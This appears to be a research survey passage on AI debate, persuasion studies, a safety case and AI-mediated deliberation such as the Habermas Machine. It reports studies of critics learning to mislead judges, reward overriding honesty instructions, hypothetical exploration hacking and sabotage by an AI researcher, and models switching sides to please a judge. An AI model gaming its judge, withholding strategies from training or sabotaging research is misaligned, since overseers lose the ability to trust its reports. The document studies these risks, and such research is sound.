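### Training systems that choose their own answers

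In 2026, Wells and colleagues directly tested how training affects the answers a model chooses. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, another criticised it, and a judge model decided whether the solution was right. The researchers compared training the proposer this way with training it without a critic and training it on the answer key. When the judge was weaker than the debaters, proposals became more accurate with a critic than without one, though less accurate than with the answer key. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, the procedures gave similar results. These were single training runs, so small differences mean little.

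The critic also learned to mislead the judge into rejecting more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. A proposer can still learn to be right under such a judge if correct solutions remain more likely to win than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and later only 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still 20 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one.

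Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested for reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit systematic errors in its reward, so the reward rises while the quality of its work falls. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. It voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. In the baseline, the judge saw the solution without any criticism.

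| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, a gain of only two points. Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics make this gain look more certain than it is, because the calculations treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

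The results after the peak matter more, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and may train for too long. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the right answers. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak and the verdicts informative for much longer. It also slowed learning, because half of the training went into the critic and stability required smaller adjustments.

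This result depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, the critic exploited the judge and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think players trained to debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues got different results from Wells and colleagues, and they attribute some of the difference to the earlier team's use of easier problems, which its model could mostly solve before training. The limit on critiques may explain as much of the difference.

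### Instructions and rewards

A model's answers may become more accurate because it has improved at mathematics rather than because it is more honest. Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closer to testing honesty. They told the proposer to give wrong answers, and it initially did. Training overrode the instruction, and the proposer's accuracy peaked at about the same level as when it was trained without the instruction.

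The reward also overrode an instruction to be honest. The researchers told some critics that their first duty was to the truth and that they should confirm correct solutions. Those critics often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, and they behaved just like critics told to attack. Both results fit the payoff calculation, in which honesty increases the reward for the proposer but not for a critic of a correct solution. They don't show what would happen to a model that was hiding a dishonest goal of its own, and Kenton and colleagues call their instructions a relatively mild test.

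In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic only when the judge reached the right verdict, and the critic learned slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. The critic could learn to recognise the right verdict but had trouble getting the judge to accept it, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. Better incentives for critics may therefore not be enough unless the judge also improves.

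Learning to please a judge may also be easier than learning to be right. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on the answer key did noticeably worse on new problems. The ability to earn reward from an AI judge carried over to new problems more easily. Their explanation is that a model can exploit the same weakness in a judge on every problem, while learning a piece of mathematics helps with only a few.

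A weaker judge benefited from more debate. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning step by step and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, the version without a critic failed quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply helped more, bringing accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. But both debaters relied heavily on pressing the judge, which was not what the researchers had hoped for.

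### Whether persuasive skill favours the truth

Mathematics is unusual in that a judge can often check a solution. On most questions, a system that learns to win might become more persuasive without becoming more truthful, and current systems already persuade people very effectively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader held a text conversation with someone about a British policy. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, the elite debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

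The AI systems' advantage came largely from volume. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

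The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners thought that partner had lied or made things up.

These conversations had no opponent to challenge a false claim, and policy questions have no answer key, so the experiment doesn't show how often such persuaders would mislead the judge of a debate. But it does suggest that judges shouldn't rely on their own sense of who is accurate. It also supports limiting the length of speeches, as Kenton and colleagues did, since an opponent can't answer 37 claims in a short reply.

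For training, whether a system is more persuasive when it is right matters more than how persuasive it is overall. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) gives reasons to expect true claims to be more persuasive, and reasons to doubt it. True claims have more and better evidence behind them, but someone free to invent evidence can make whatever case sounds best.

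*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems arguing for a falsehood were relatively less successful with people who were already confident of the truth, but that truth and falsehood were equally persuasive to people with little confidence. In the experiment that compared AI with human persuaders, the advantage of arguing for the truth was statistically significant only for the humans.

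This is discouraging for AI debate, whose judges are meant to be people who don't know the answer. If truth and falsehood persuade such a judge equally well, she is right half the time and the incentive in the payoff table disappears. Debate has to make truth more persuasive than falsehood by giving her something she can check, such as a certified quotation or a narrow step in a calculation. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters learned to quote more, which fits this explanation.

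### What a claim of honesty would require

In a safety case, a developer sets out the evidence and reasoning for believing that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The system works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and starts afresh. Their argument needs four things to be true:

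- Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
- A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- That share stays small during use, because debate and training continue.
- The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce it. A debater might never use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Its performance would level off, and the developers would wrongly conclude it had learned to play well. Kenton and colleagues' debaters did level off, without the cycles between strategies that Irving and colleagues had feared, but a plateau can't rule out exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest training the critic further while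 the proposer stays fixed, to see whether it finds new objections. They admit they don't know how to get a firm guarantee.

The second claim needs judges who rarely make systematic errors and a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind as the protocol. Guan and Hou trained language models on it and report in *When Debate Fails* that its theoretical assumptions did not hold in practice, including the assumption that each side plays close to its best strategy. Under the safety case, any wrong answer also counts as dishonest. By that standard, Kenton and colleagues' best debate-trained models were dishonest about a quarter of the time, although many of those errors were surely just mathematical mistakes.

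Continued training supports the third claim only if it is frequent enough to correct the system before its behaviour drifts far. The fourth claim depends on how the remaining errors are distributed. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per project, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in any one project is less than one in a million. But if errors cluster, there could be 30 bad actions in every third project and none in the rest, with the same 1% average. Errors may well cluster, since judges' systematic errors are likely to concern particular subjects. Buhl and colleagues add a final check in which a paper must survive several debates, but if the judges share a blind spot, every debate could miss the same flaw.

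They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally that this kind of safety case pays too little attention to reducing hazards throughout a system's life, which established practice in safety-critical industries requires. The sketch would also fail where a single error could be disastrous, and it leaves out questions that involve value judgements.

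## Moral questions and deliberation mediated by AI

Buhl and colleagues left value judgements out of their safety case, but many important decisions depend on such judgements. In the early 2000s, for example, Americans disagreed about who should get priority for kidney transplants. The rules took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life they stood to gain. Critics asked whether the rules were unfair to the elderly and ignored how urgently some patients needed a kidney. Producing a new formula, which weighs ten factors, took 20 years of consultation, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026).

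Doctors can count how many patients survive under the new formula, but they can't look up whether it is fair. If two AI systems debated its fairness in front of a judge, it isn't obvious what would make her verdict right.

### What a moral verdict could be right about

Moral realists think there is a fact about who ought to get a kidney, whatever anybody believes. If they are right, a researcher could score debates only on cases where she already feels sure of the answer, such as whether a hospital may sell places on the waiting list, and hope that the results carry over to harder cases. Bowman worried about whether results would carry over in this way for factual questions. With moral questions, the researcher may also be wrong about the easy cases, since many people once felt sure that slavery was acceptable. Agreement between people who started with very different moral views would be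 further evidence that an answer is right, provided that moral facts influence what people believe.

On Habermas's later view, a norm is right if everyone it affects would accept it in an ideal discussion. *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I* (Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues) describes a related idea from the theorists Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who judged arguments by whether they persuade an audience. To avoid rewarding trickery, the audience can be especially rational, or even imaginary and all-knowing. If rightness is what informed people would accept, a researcher can test whether a short debate predicts the outcome of a better discussion. She might show one group a 20-minute debate about kidneys and give another group a month with doctors and patients. The second group's verdict would still only estimate what ideal participants would say.

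A moral view might also be right for a person if it fits the rest of her judgements. The philosopher John Rawls called this fit reflective equilibrium. Suppose the judge believes that age shouldn't affect medical care and that a kidney should go where it adds the most years of life. When a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old need the same kidney, she has to give up one belief or limit it. Researchers can count the contradictions in her answers before and after a debate, and ask months later whether she still accepts the verdict. But she can become consistent by changing either belief, just as Betz's debater could escape a contradiction in two ways. Two judges may therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be consistent, and a bigot whose views are consistent would also meet this standard.

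Whichever view is correct, a verdict shouldn't depend on which debater spoke first. Testing for this kind of dependence can show that a debate is unreliable, but a debate that passes may still be unreliable.

### Irving's case for debating ethics

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that on moral questions he would like to know what a person would conclude if she thought for a very long time and considered every counterargument. He compared this to reflective equilibrium. Nobody can think for that long, but two debaters could search through the possible arguments and show her the most important ones. If the question were what the world should do next, he would expect the debaters to argue about ethics and even about the nature of morality.

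His main example is an experiment in which employers received pairs of résumés that were identical except for the name. Applicants with white-sounding names got significantly more replies than those with black-sounding names. In amplification, an earlier proposal by Christiano, people break a hard question into easier ones themselves, so an employer who doesn't notice this bias may never ask about it. A debater who could win by pointing out the bias has a reason to do so. Irving therefore expects debate to catch some mistakes that amplification would miss.

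Irving also assumes that someone with a better way of making a decision could explain it. He admits that the explanation might be a rationalisation, but hopes that bringing out all the relevant arguments will still lead to better answers.

Moral debates are difficult to judge because they can end on a question that no reference work settles. In a practice debate about quantum computing, a debater who misstated a definition would have lost as soon as the judge looked it up. Debaters arguing about who should get a kidney might narrow their dispute to whether a year of life is worth as much at 70 as at 30. The judge's answer is the evidence the debate needs if rightness is coherence among her own beliefs. But if there are moral facts independent of her beliefs, she may be wrong, and the honest debater has nothing more to show her.

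Irving suggested two ways to test debate on such questions. The first uses the paired résumés and doesn't require knowing how good an applicant is. Changing the name shouldn't change the verdict, so debate fails if a skilled debater can use the name against the applicant. However, a judge who rejected everybody would pass. In the second test, two experts who agree on an answer debate it after a coin toss decides which of them has to lie. This measures whether debate leads the judge to the experts' view. But if both experts shared a prejudice, a debater who exposed it would count as the liar.

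Irving was unsure how much debaters should know about the judge. In the quantum computing debate, the judge misunderstood the question from the start and the honest side never found out, which made its case harder to win. Telling debaters more about the judge would help them avoid this, but it would also show them which biases to exploit. He thought that if debate is safe only when the debaters know little about the judge, it may not be worth using with very capable systems.

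### Arguing for what the judge prefers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested what models do with such information. They gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model gave stable answers. They treated these answers as the model's beliefs, although they call this a relatively weak way to measure belief.

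A model then chose which side to argue after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's earlier answer. If the model had put duty above revenge, for instance, the judge might be a vindictive person who sympathised with vigilantes. The models often switched to the side this judge would favour, but rarely switched when they got no description. Two of them switched more often when they expected an opponent and two when they didn't, so expecting a rebuttal didn't reliably stop them from switching.

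The models were instructed to convince the judge, so choosing the easier side was a sensible way to follow the instructions. But rewards for winning could also teach a model to choose the easier side, and its opening answer to a moral question would then repeat what users already thought.

The switch wouldn't have helped the models win, because the judge, a weaker model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) told to be objective, never saw its own description. All four debaters won more often when they argued for the position they had first endorsed. Carro and colleagues think this supports Irving's claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

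A simpler explanation is that the judge favored the same views as the debaters. In debates where both sides spoke at once, it heard each question argued 24 times by different pairs of models and chose the same side about 85% of the time on average. Choosing at random would have produced about 58% agreement, so the judge probably had firm views of its own. The debaters tended to settle conflicts in the same way as one another, for example by putting the law above a promise, and the judge may well have shared their views. If it sided with the shared view 85% of the time whoever defended it, every debater would win 85% of its debates when arguing for that view and 15% when arguing against it, even if it argued equally well both times. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions on which the judge disagrees with the debaters.

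A second judge, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without seeing the debates. It rated a model's arguments against its own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported than its arguments for that view. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, but they aren't sure this applies to AI. The better-rated arguments were on the side that tended to lose, which also suggests that the first judge was responding to something other than their quality.

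In five of the six pairings of models, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain when the debaters took turns. Each model argued both sides and spoke both first and second, so the advantage came from the order. These debates were therefore unreliable on any view of morality, because speaking order should not affect which side wins.

### A mediator instead of a judge

A mediator doesn't pick a winner, so it may suit disputes in which neither side is simply wrong. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It consists of two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model now several generations old.

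Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and returns the winning statements. The members rank these statements themselves and write private criticisms of the top one, and the system produces revised versions for a second vote. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

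The election method must handle nearly identical drafts. Suppose three members favour any draft that supports a lower voting age, and two favour the only draft that opposes it. If there are three supporting drafts and each supporter votes for a different one, the opposing draft wins with two votes. The Habermas Machine uses a ranked method that prevents this vote splitting.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most came from an online recruitment platform, but a smaller group that matched the population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the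 machine beats professionals. The machine's statements were also about a fifth longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

Revision also helped, as participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it only because they had put more work into it, so another experiment included a version of the machine that never saw the criticisms. Groups ranked the statements that took account of the criticisms higher.

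Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller share of a group from the larger. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and if one person in the minority joins the majority, it scores 60. Agreement rose after AI mediation, but not when people only read one another's opinions. Support for the majority position grew, but conformity doesn't seem to fully explain this, because it should have moved groups with opposite majorities in opposite directions, and on controversial questions groups tended to move the same way. The researchers report that bias in the AI doesn't explain these shifts either.

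### Uses and criticism

The citizens' assembly replicated the main findings with a more representative sample, but the same team ran it. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues discussed using the machine with much larger groups. Participants would still have to read, write and return for later rounds. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by having AI representatives deliberate for them. That makes it harder to say whose agreement the process produces, because the people may never have considered the arguments that changed their representatives' positions.

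*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The participants didn't see what an AI mediator would write, so experience might change their minds.

Other critics object to the aim. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussions to be designed to produce consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Suppose four members of a group would give one statement 9 out of 10 and the fifth would give it 2, while all five would give another statement 6. A rule that maximises the average rating would select the first statement, by 7.6 to 6, but a rule that favours the least satisfied member would select the second.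 Whoever sets the rule therefore decides how much a minority's objection counts before the group has said anything. Google DeepMind researchers had tried both rules in an earlier system. The Habermas Machine weighted minority views roughly in proportion at first, but gave them extra weight after participants criticised the initial statement.

A mediator also has power over what people hear. *Unleashing the transformative power of deliberation with contextual citizens* presents a formal model of deliberation that assumes the facilitator means well and citizens follow its recommendations. Real participants would need some way to check the facilitator's intentions before following its advice.

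AI can also help a discussion without aiming at agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each political conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase their messages. The other person thought the conversation was better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither person's policy positions changed.

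### When endorsement is evidence

People can endorse a statement because it is right, well written, or too vague to disagree with. Their endorsement is evidence for the statement only if they are more likely to endorse right statements than wrong ones.

Suppose a group without a mediator would endorse 60% of right statements and 30% of wrong ones. Someone who thinks a statement equally likely to be right or wrong should become 67% confident in it when the group endorses it. If a mediator very good at finding words people like leads the group to endorse 90% of right statements and 80% of wrong ones, endorsement should raise her confidence only to 53%. A mediator can therefore make agreement more common but less informative. Nobody knows whether the Habermas Machine does this, because measuring it would require questions with known answers.

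How much the group's endorsement matters also depends on what makes a moral claim right. If a claim is right when informed people would accept it, endorsement is closer to the right kind of evidence, provided the group is informed and includes the people the decision affects. Participants in these experiments wrote opinions averaging 65 words, and the procedure included no check of their factual claims. If a claim is instead right for a person when it fits her other beliefs, she would also need to find that it still fits after thinking about it alone.

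### Models that argue among themselves

A developer might instead have several models discuss a question until they agree. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that this improves factual accuracy and reasoning. But any improvement could come from having several answers rather than from the discussion, and the model copies that Choi and colleagues tested did better when they voted without discussion.

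In a simple model, discussion removes the advantage of having several answers. If five copies each have an independent 60% chance of being right and vote immediately, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each copy instead keeps adopting the answer of a randomly chosen copy until all five agree, a right answer is no more likely to spread than a wrong one, so the group is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single copy. Choi and colleagues explain their results with a more general version of this argument. Discussion beats voting only if copies are more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and by enough to make up for the loss of independent answers.

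Models can also reach agreement quickly without becoming more accurate. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* mentions experiments in which panels of experts agreed sooner with help from language models, but faster agreement is not evidence that the panels were right. On moral questions, even a unanimous vote among models may reflect only similarities in their training.

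### Checking a single model's argument

Most people who ask an AI system for advice have no opponent or panel to help them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out conditions under which a person can still rely on the system's argument. She needs a series of checks that each have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system says. She rejects the claim as soon as one check fails and accepts it only after enough have passed. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as checks, so a long and reassuring conversation may provide no evidence for the claim.

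Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule satisfies 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. The organiser picks one requirement at random and compares it with the records. If the schedule has a conflict, she has at least a 1% chance of picking it. If she also makes a mistake in one check out of ten, her chance of catching the conflict falls to 0.9%, and she needs 332 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, which is more work than checking every requirement once. Over 332 checks, an organiser who wrongly fails just one in a hundred would also reject a perfect schedule 96% of the time.

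Stronger checks make the method practical. If each check exposes a false claim half the time and she does 99% of them correctly, a false claim has less than a 4% chance of passing five checks. A true claim would pass all five at least 95% of the time, as long as the model supplies what she asks for. Small checks can be safer than one complete check if people make fewer mistakes on them. However, the researchers assumed their figures for human reliability and did not test any people.

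They did run simulations in which a weaker model questioned a stronger one. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers without revision and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder test, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was right. The weaker model could ask any question, and nothing guaranteed that its questions would expose an error.

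The method doesn't cover contested judgements, because no check has a known chance of exposing a false one. It can test whether a decision respects a requirement that people already accept. Suppose they agree that an applicant's name should make no difference to a hiring system, and they test the system on pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. If it treats the two résumés differently in at least 2% of pairs, a random sample of 149 pairs has at least a 95% chance of including one of them. A system that passes might still be unfair in ways unrelated to names, and people would have to argue about those without known correct answers to check against.
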